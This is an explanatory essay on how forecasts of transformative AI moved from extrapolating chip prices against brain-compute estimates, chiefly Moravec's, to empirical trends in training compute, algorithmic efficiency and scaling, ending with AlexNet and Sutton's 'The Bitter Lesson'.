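# How arguments for transformative AI shifted from hardware extrapolation to empirical scaling

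## What a trend must show to support a forecast of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters estimate when it will arrive by extrapolating something they can already measure. For several decades they mostly extrapolated the falling price of computing, which they compared with an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. From about 2017, researchers could also extrapolate how a model's errors shrink as its developers use more computation to train it, how much computation better methods save and, more recently, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete.

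All of these trends are several steps removed from transformative AI, the event the forecaster wants to date. Halving the price of a chip contributes to transformative AI only if someone buys many of the chips and trains a model on them, the model is good at important work, and people use it. A forecast depends on every one of these steps, including those it leaves unstated.

### Transformative AI and human-level AI

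The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one that any of three developments would satisfy. AI systems could become able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition. They could perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver.

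AI could be transformative without matching people at everything, but the usual definitions of human-level AI require something close to that. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can, and "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of experts, means one that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Karnofsky's example of AI that is transformative but not human-level is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. It might be very bad at many other jobs. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before human-level AI, or after it if the first human-level systems cost far more to run than a salary.

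Readers tended to underestimate how big a change Open Philanthropy had in mind. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* attributes this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale intended, it charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The transition that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars.

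Two people can agree about every trend line and still forecast different dates for transformative AI, because one may mean a change like electricity and the other a change like the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain as nuclear weapons changed warfare, "transformative" AI would change most of life as electricity did, and "radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only the top level corresponds to Karnofsky's definition. Economists have tried to set a threshold they can measure. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) requires AI to raise the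 growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average.

### The chain from chips to society

Seven quantities connect the price of a chip to a change in society. For each one, the table shows the evidence forecasters had when they worked mainly from chip prices and the evidence they have had since about 2017.

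| Link | Forecasts from chip prices | Forecasts since about 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance: how much computation a dollar buys | Decades of data | Decades of data |
| Spending: how many dollars developers put in | Usually an assumption, such as the price of one affordable machine | Estimates of developers' budgets |
| Training compute: the total number of operations used to train a model | Usually absent | Estimates for individual models |
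| Algorithmic efficiency: how little training compute a method needs for a fixed level of performance | An assumption that software would keep up | Estimates from comparing older and newer methods |
| Loss: a model's average error in predicting unseen text | Absent | Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that link compute to loss |
| Ability at real tasks | An assumption that brain-sized hardware would bring brain-like ability | Tests, including the length of task a system can complete |
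| Effect on society | An assumption | Mostly still an assumption, with some economic models |

The price-performance trend in the first row is famous because of Moore's law, which is strictly about the number of transistors on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components per chip would minimize the cost of each component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the trend line went through just five data points, and in 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. People now use "Moore's law" to mean that transistor counts double at about this slower rate. Price-performance rose alongside transistor counts for a long time because smaller transistors also made chips faster and cheaper.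 The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive, who was talking about chip performance rather than transistor counts.

Early forecasts measured computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. AI researchers now count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A speed (FLOP per second) is easily confused with a total (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Training compute is the total FLOP performed by all the chips in a training run. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, took about 5 ×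 10²⁶ FLOP as of mid-2026. A single A100 at top speed would need about 50,000 years to perform that many. Numbers this large are simpler to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

Training compute grows when chips improve and when developers spend more, and in recent years most of the growth has come from spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The cost of training has risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The product of the last two rates is 5.2, which is close to 5 given that the periods differ. Measured in orders of magnitude, better chips account for about a quarter of that growth, so a forecast that extrapolated only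 the price of chips through this period would have missed the other three quarters.

Better methods add a further multiplier. If researchers find ways each year to reach the same performance with half the compute, then, in the terms of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), "effective compute" doubles every 12 months even if nobody buys a chip. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year:

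$$E = D \times H \times S$$

Here *D* is the money spent, *H* is how many FLOP a dollar buys, and *S* is how many FLOP of the reference year's methods one FLOP is now worth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, is an early example of this calculation. It combines a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 with gains from better algorithms to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which implies that *S* is 25. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, better algorithms also improve chips already in data centres, whereas better hardware helps only those who buy the new chips.

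Effective compute conveniently combines several trends into one number, but this is also a reason to treat it with some suspicion. *S* need not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces it with a function *f(C)*, defined so that the new method with compute *C*/*f(C)* performs as well as the old method with compute *C*. For example, a method might cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small training run and by a factor of ten in a huge one. A multiplier measured on small models would then be wrong for large ones, and algorithms could appear to improve from year to year only because training runs are getting bigger. *GATE* also leaves out the supply and quality of data.

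A forecast must also link loss to ability, and this link is weaker than the one between compute and loss. Heim and Koessler say that improvements in loss tend to accompany improvements in ability, and they call compute an imperfect proxy. One reason is that developers keep working on a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this later work can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommended counting only pretraining compute, because scaling laws described only that stage and later stages typically used about 1 percent as much compute. That convention was reasonable in 2024, but it becomes a poor one if developers start to use much more compute in the later stages.

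A model's ability also depends on how much computation is used to run it. Training happens once and produces the model's parameters, a large collection of numbers that the developer can copy freely. Running the model, which researchers call inference, takes computation at every use. A brain's computing power is a speed, so it can be compared with the hardware needed to run an AI system, but it does not directly show how much computation is needed to train one. Developers can partly substitute inference for training, for example by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *GATE* assumes that one to two extra orders of magnitude of inference computation can replace one order of magnitude of training computation, up to a limit of a few orders of magnitude.

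The price of inference helps determine whether AI meets Karnofsky's condition of doing people's work for about what people cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the price of real work fell at the same rate, an AI system that costs a hundred times the human wage for a task would become competitive in two to three years.

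Even cheap and able systems change little until people reorganize their work around them, and this last step is the least well measured. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) highlights the economist Ben Jones's argument that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation however much machine intelligence was available. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this step using the share of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, and how far it replaces workers rather than assisting them. Its three scenarios put US output in 2030 at 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent above what it would be without AI. The paper assigns them no probabilities, and its model leaves out advances in robotics. The twentyfold spread over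 four years suggests that even a perfect forecast of the earlier steps would leave a wide range of possible economic effects.

### From a growth rate to a date

The arithmetic that turns a trend into a date is short. Let *P* be the present level of some quantity, *R* the level that transformative AI supposedly requires, and *g* the factor by which the quantity grows each year. After *T* years the level is *P* × *g*ᵀ. Set that equal to *R* and take logarithms:

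$$T = \frac{\log(R/P)}{\log g}$$

Suppose the requirement is a million times the present level, or just under 20 doublings. The wait is about 30 years if the quantity doubles every 18 months, but only about 10 years if it grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings.

Suppose the forecaster has underestimated the requirement by a factor of ten. That is 3.3 doublings, so the true date is about 5 years later at the slow rate and 1.7 years later at the fast one. Choosing the wrong growth rate matters more, because it moves the date by 20 years. At the slow rate, the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten thousand to move the date that far.

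This happens because the requirement enters the formula only through its logarithm. Each order of magnitude of error in the requirement shifts the forecast by the same number of years (1/log₁₀ *g*), whether the gap is large or small. An error in the growth rate scales the entire wait, so it shifts the forecast by more years when the target is further away. Close to the target, an error in the requirement can matter more than an error in the growth rate. With only a factor of ten left to go, a tenfold error in the requirement either doubles the wait or eliminates it.

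The formula also holds *g* constant, but fast growth cannot always last. If the quantity in the invented example grew fourfold a year for five years and then fell back to doubling every 18 months, the wait would be 20 years, twice the wait projected from the early data. Spending is the trend most obviously at risk of such a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would raise it from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion.

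*Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, applies the formula to estimate when hardware as fast as a brain would cost no more than a human worker. It uses ranges for all three inputs, including growth in price-performance of 16 to 78 percent a year. At 16 percent growth, the estimates run from 41 years in the future to 14 years in the past. The 41-year estimate assumes the largest gap those ranges allow, and with the same gap but 78 percent growth, it falls to about 10 years.

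AI Impacts gave a 30 percent chance that hardware had already passed the human level. Human-level AI had plainly not appeared, so AI Impacts took this estimate as some evidence against the idea that hardware matters much more than software. A year earlier, Karnofsky had similarly concluded that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, and that this had "very limited relevance" for forecasting what AI could do.

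## 1965 to 2005: forecasts from brain size and the falling price of computing

The best-known early estimate of the brain's processing power comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who took up the question because he was trying to make a robot see. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that at Stanford in the 1970s, the laboratory's computer needed seconds just to access every point of one camera image, and hours to match the views from two cameras. Human vision does far more in a tenth of a second. Moravec concluded that computers were much too slow for human-level AI, and he spent the next three decades estimating how much faster they needed to be and when they would reach that speed.

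### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is fairly simple, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do something similar, so it offered a rough exchange rate between nerve tissue and computer instructions. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. The vision programs used about 100 instructions for each detection. Doing the retina's job therefore takes

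$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS.

A human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec put at 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, matching the whole brain takes 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS, which is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This is much less than simulating a brain cell by cell would take. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to imitate a real neuron. The estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of thousands of neurons, so it assumes that someone will find programs for planning a meal or following a conversation that are as efficient as the existing ones for detecting edges. Moravec also estimated the brain's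 memory at 100 million megabytes, or one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips were equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction. Values of 1/3 or 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible, so the match fits brain estimates ten times lower or higher just as well.

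The other half of the forecast is a graph of how many MIPS $1,000 could buy from 1900 to 1997. Computation per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. It doubled about every two years in the decades after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, nearly a million times short of the brain estimate, or about 20 doublings. Doubling every year would close the gap around 2017, and doubling every 18 months would close it around 2027. Moravec concluded that home computers would have 100 million MIPS before 2030, which allowed for growth to slow to its 1980s pace.

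He chose home computers because he thought machines with humanlike abilities would make economic sense once their computing hardware cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to surpass the brain within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a single person when people are plentiful.

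### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By 1998 researchers had worked on AI for about half a century, and on Moravec's scale their computers had barely reached the power of an insect's nervous system. To forecast humanlike machines within a few decades, Moravec had to explain why those decades would go so much better than the previous ones. He argued that AI had not yet benefited from cheaper computing. General computer power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

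Researchers had taken the gains in computing as lower prices instead of higher speed. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, traces the cost of their machines. In the mid-1960s, when the United States was spending heavily on defence research after the launch of Sputnik, AI laboratories had $10 million supercomputers. Funding fell after the Vietnam War, and in the 1970s the laboratories used $1 million machines. They moved to $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in the decade. More people had their own computer, but it was about as fast as the one their predecessors had shared.

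Once researchers were using personal computers, their machines could not get much cheaper, so the falling price of computing finally gave them faster ones. According to Moravec, the power available to individual AI programs doubled yearly after 1990 and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs learned to read print and transcribe speech, and robots drove across the country. A theorem prover that ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

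Moravec had two more pieces of evidence that speed was the cause. In computer vision, where he knew the programs well, each tenfold increase in speed had brought a recognisable new ability. Programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Chess had also avoided the long stall. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily for forty years.

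This is fair evidence that slow computers held AI back, but not that speed was the only thing missing. The programs of the 1990s also used different methods. Moravec himself observed that programs for reading text used hand-written rules at 10 MIPS and learned from examples above 100 MIPS. Faster computers may have contributed to this change by making the learning methods worth using. But someone still had to invent those methods, and a graph of MIPS cannot show how long that takes.

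### What Moravec forecast for 2010

The 1998 forecast was the latest of several. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how they changed:

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | In about 20 years |
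| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

Between the mid-1970s and 1988, Moravec's forecast date moved from the 1980s to the 2020s, mostly because the assumed budget fell from a few billion dollars to $10,000. Price-performance has to double about 18 times to make up for a budget several hundred thousand times smaller. The tenfold rise in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds only three or four doublings. That estimate rose again in 1998 because Moravec switched from scaling up the retina by neuron count to scaling it up by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

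Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations per second. If the price trend continued, he wrote, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 by 2030. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks forecasts from brain size never work, presented this as a failed prediction of human-level AI around 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and several others replied that Yudkowsky had misread the book.

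The 2010 date in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is a forecast about the price of hardware, conditional on the trend continuing. He gave later dates for machines with human abilities. The book put "human equivalence" forty years away, in 2028, and Kirkus Reviews, reviewing it in 1988, quoted his belief that robots with human intelligence would be common "within fifty years", or by 2038. Ten years later, well before anyone was arguing about the date, Moravec summarised the book as having predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years. A 2010 date for human-level machines would also contradict his explanation for AI's long stall, which was that AI researchers do not get to use $10 million machines.

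Yudkowsky's reading has some basis in the book, which uses "human equivalence" without always distinguishing a computer fast enough to act like a person from one that actually does. A reader who misses the difference can mistake the supercomputer date for an AI date. By 1999 Moravec distinguished the two more clearly. His article *Rise of the Robots* put a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities at 2040, at least ten years after the hardware.

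The forecast of "before 2010" was too cautious about supercomputers. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

### Good, Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg

The argument that intelligent machines would transform society is older than any of these hardware estimates. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but he had no trend line to support that date. He also did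 not think fast hardware would be enough. Williams (2026) notes in *Musing On AI From 1964* that Good believed a breakthrough would require a better understanding of the brain and of human thought.

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge estimated when Good's intelligence explosion would happen, based largely on the steady improvement of computers. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and cited Moravec's view that hardware as powerful as the brain was 10 to 40 years away. Vinge also considered that software might not keep up with hardware. In that case, he thought, people would be unable to automate the design of better chips, and hardware progress would level off early in the 21st century.

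The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's wiring. About 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, carrying 100 signals a second of about 5 bits, come to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom extrapolated from the fastest supercomputers instead of home computers, with doubling times of 12 to 18 months. On this basis, hardware would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. For software, he proposed that researchers use neuroscience to learn how the brain is laid out and how its connections change with experience, build a network on the same plan, and let it learn from rich sensory input much as an infant does.

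The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most detailed use of the price curve. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to match in about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used an estimate of 10¹⁶ and forecast that a machine would pass as human in conversation by 2029. He expected the software to come from the brain too, arguing that brain scanning was also improving exponentially and would let scientists work out the brain's methods and copy them by the late 2020s.

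Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had read Kurzweil and arrived at a similar date. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he kept his earlier forecast for human-level AI, which had a mean of 2028. Legg expected computing power and the quantity of data to keep growing exponentially, and he thought this would give researchers a growing incentive to find learning algorithms that could use them. His assumption about software, which did not require anyone to understand the brain first, is the closest in this group to what happened.

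Apart from Good, all of these forecasters put the decisive date between 2004 and 2040, even though their estimates of the brain's capacity differ by a factor of a thousand or more. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they were all extending much the same curve, and at one doubling a year a thousandfold difference shifts the date by only ten years.

### The objections, and Moravec's replies

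John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec recalls him joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. His position was defensible in the 1970s, when programs that reasoned with symbols had already beaten people in some specialised areas. Moravec replied that conscious reasoning is only the surface of human thought and that most of the work underneath is unconscious. In vision, for example, even a brilliant program has to look at the whole image, and that alone took seconds on the laboratory's computer. This refutes McCarthy's view for robots that see. It is still an open question whether some ingenious program could reason at a human level on a 1-MIPS machine, although nobody has come close to writing one.

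In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one that any AI researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, funders could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the largest, Moravec needed to show that the largest computers had also been stuck at 1 MIPS, because his figures were for typical ones.

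Moravec replied that, outside exceptional areas such as chess, AI researchers had never had supercomputers, and that the whole field's computing budget over several decades would not have paid for a serious one. A few laboratories received Connection Machines, which linked thousands of small processors. Moravec spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to run his robot program on one, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop computer. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of the sites would have multiplied their computing by 100, and estimated the gain at about seven years. But he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the remaining sites would still be better off.

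A few days later Moravec responded with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers start with 100-MIPS computers, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20. If ten researchers get $10 million machines instead, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. This was a large concession, because it made progress depend on the number of people trying things as well as the speed of their computers, and the 1998 forecast contained no estimate of that number. Hanson asked for a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers would get out of a given amount of computing, but neither of them had the data to fit one.

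Hanson also doubted the evidence from vision, speech and chess. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on fast computers. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge someone would have to enter. In such fields there was no particular reason to expect ability to follow processor speed. Moravec agreed that human intuition rests on terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and thought robots would acquire it in stages, as animals had in evolution. When Hanson pressed him on whether faster hardware would speed that up, Moravec said only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases and that for now computing power determined the pace of progress. I think Hanson had the better of this exchange, because the source of the knowledge turned out to matter as much as processor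 speed.

Other commentators disputed the brain estimate. Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, objected in the same commentary that the retina is unusually regular and flat and may be a poor guide to the densely connected cortex. His own rough count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neuron count would lower the requirement to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Moravec defended volume as the better measure because one large neuron with many synapses may do the work of dozens of small ones. He acknowledged that the retina could be either more or less efficient than the rest of the brain. At the doubling times he was using, even the hundredfold difference moves the forecast date by only seven to ten years.

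Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, thought the emphasis on speed was altogether mistaken. Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that would perform enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, and little had come of it. Duch thought an intelligent machine needed both speed and the right structure, and that nobody knew what that structure was. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, and no one expects better organisation to give a mouse human intelligence, yet AI researchers had been working with a shortfall in computing power that he estimated at a hundred millionfold.

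Dan Clemmensen, an engineer, suggested that specialised or reprogrammable chips might provide the necessary computing power years before general-purpose computers did. Moravec agreed that special hardware, such as graphics chips, sometimes helps, but he expected the advantage to be short-lived. He was wrong, as graphics chips later became the standard hardware for training AI.

### What happened when the hardware arrived

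Computing reached Moravec's figure at about the time he predicted, though the exact date depends on what price counts as affordable. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. Grace thought a $1,000 threshold was far too strict, because a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about $1 million. Hardware of that speed reaches $1 million more than a decade before it reaches $1,000. It met the $1,000 threshold in about 2020, when Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The card's 10 gigabytes of memory are a ten-thousandth of what Moravec thought a brain holds. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate" on speed and price.

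Kurzweil's forecast, based on a larger requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, was less accurate. At the prices Grace found, that much computing power cost $1,000 an hour in 2015, and the graphics card of 2020 was about 300 times too slow.

Moravec had meanwhile become more cautious. In a 2009 passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that cost reductions had abated since 1990, that a home computer now had about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which put the hardware between 2029 and 2039. The slowdown was real for home computers. Their speed had risen from 100 MIPS in 1997 to 10,000 in 2009, doubling about every 22 months, and processor clock speeds had stopped rising around 2005. But Grace knew of no evidence that the price of computation in general was falling more slowly, and 2015 prices were within about a factor of three of Moravec's old graph. Graphics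 chips, which do many simple calculations at once, probably account for much of the difference between home computers and computation in general.

In 2015 anyone could rent a brain's worth of computing, by Moravec's measure, for less than the minimum wage in a rich country, but nobody had a program that made it behave like a person. AI Impacts later used this kind of evidence against the idea that hardware matters much more than software. It counts less against Moravec's own forecast, which allowed another decade or more for humanlike robots to arrive.

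Moravec's forecast left out training, and he never worked out how much computing it would need. He did foresee that training would be separate from use. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from big sets of examples, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot. A computer a thousand times as fast as his estimate for the brain performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, and the largest training run known by mid-2026 took more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI used far less, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020, but that would still have taken the $699 graphics card more than 300 years. The card can run a small language model quite well if someone else has already trained the model and it fits in the card's memory.

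When a commentator named David Villa suggested in 1998 that proving human-level AI possible would be worth $20 million, Moravec replied that it would really cost hundreds of millions and that too few people believed in it for anyone to pay that much. He also argued that spending more increased computing power only linearly, while waiting increased it exponentially. In his exchange with Hanson, however, he added that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Once companies were willing to spend that much, the price of a home computer was no longer a useful guide to when AI would reach a given level, and the answer to Hanson's question became the largest computer rather than the typical one.

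The abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec expected. He predicted robots with the spatial sense of a lizard by 2010, then mouselike learning, monkeylike imagination and finally, around 2040, humanlike reasoning. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that the lizard-level machines would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No such general household robot was on the market in 2010, and in 2026 Gwern contrasted language models that write, code and reason well with robots that were still largely confined to factories.

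According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Moravec, now 77, said in an interview that year that AI is broadly on the track he laid out, but he admitted one important misjudgement. He had expected advanced AI to be a modular program in which people had coded each function, and did not foresee that neural networks would develop their abilities from data, or that they would pass for human in conversation so soon.

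## 2005 to 2026: from the price of chips to the compute spent on training

Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2005 because engineers could no longer make chips faster without making them hotter. Until then they had relied on Dennard scaling, a pattern that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a chip uses depends on how many transistors it has (*N*), how much charge each one takes to switch (its capacitance, *C*), the voltage (*V*) and the clock frequency (*f*):

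$$P \propto N \times C \times V^2 \times f$$

If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of *k*, *k*² times as many fit on the chip. Each has 1/*k* of the capacitance and can run at 1/*k* of the voltage and *k* times the frequency. The power used for switching is proportional to the number of transistors times capacitance, frequency and the square of voltage, so the *k*s cancel and the chip uses the same power as before. In a typical generation of chips, *k* was about 1.4, so manufacturers got twice as many transistors running 40 percent faster, with no extra heat.

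This broke down because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch, and if its voltage is too low it does not turn off properly, so current leaks through it constantly. At a fixed voltage, the same 1.4-fold shrink would double the chip's power. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 processor in 2004, and twenty years later ordinary desktop chips ran at only about 4 to 6 gigahertz.

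Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip. More processors help only if a programmer can split the work into parts that run at the same time. Drawing images splits up very well because a computer can calculate each pixel separately, and graphics chips had long contained many simple processors. Neural networks also split up well, because most of their work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and few of those calculations depend on one another.

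After 2005, how fast computing got cheaper depended on the task. For neural networks, it kept getting cheaper at a fair pace. Nvidia's GTX 580, a $499 graphics card from 2010, had 512 small processors and a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. The $699 card that reached Moravec's brain estimate in 2020 was 19 times as fast. Performance per dollar had risen about 13-fold, doubling every 2.6 years.

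### AlexNet and "The Bitter Lesson"

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used two GTX 580 graphics cards to train a neural network, later known as AlexNet, for the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. AlexNet learned its visual features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, while most of its rivals used features designed by hand.

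The basic design was more than twenty years old, as Yann LeCun had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet also used newer training tricks and needed a labelled collection of photographs that had taken other researchers years to assemble, so computing power was not the only thing that had changed. But the training took five to six days on cards costing about $1,000 together, and it would have been far too slow on the computers of 1989. This fits Moravec's explanation for the decades at 1 MIPS quite well, because an existing method started to work when an ordinary researcher could afford enough computing.

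Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned cases like this into a general rule in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay of March 2019. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually a simpler method does better by using much more computation to search through possibilities or learn from data. Sutton's examples were chess, where deep search beat programs built around human strategy; Go, where search and self-play did the same twenty years later; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the losers were usually the experts who knew the problem best.

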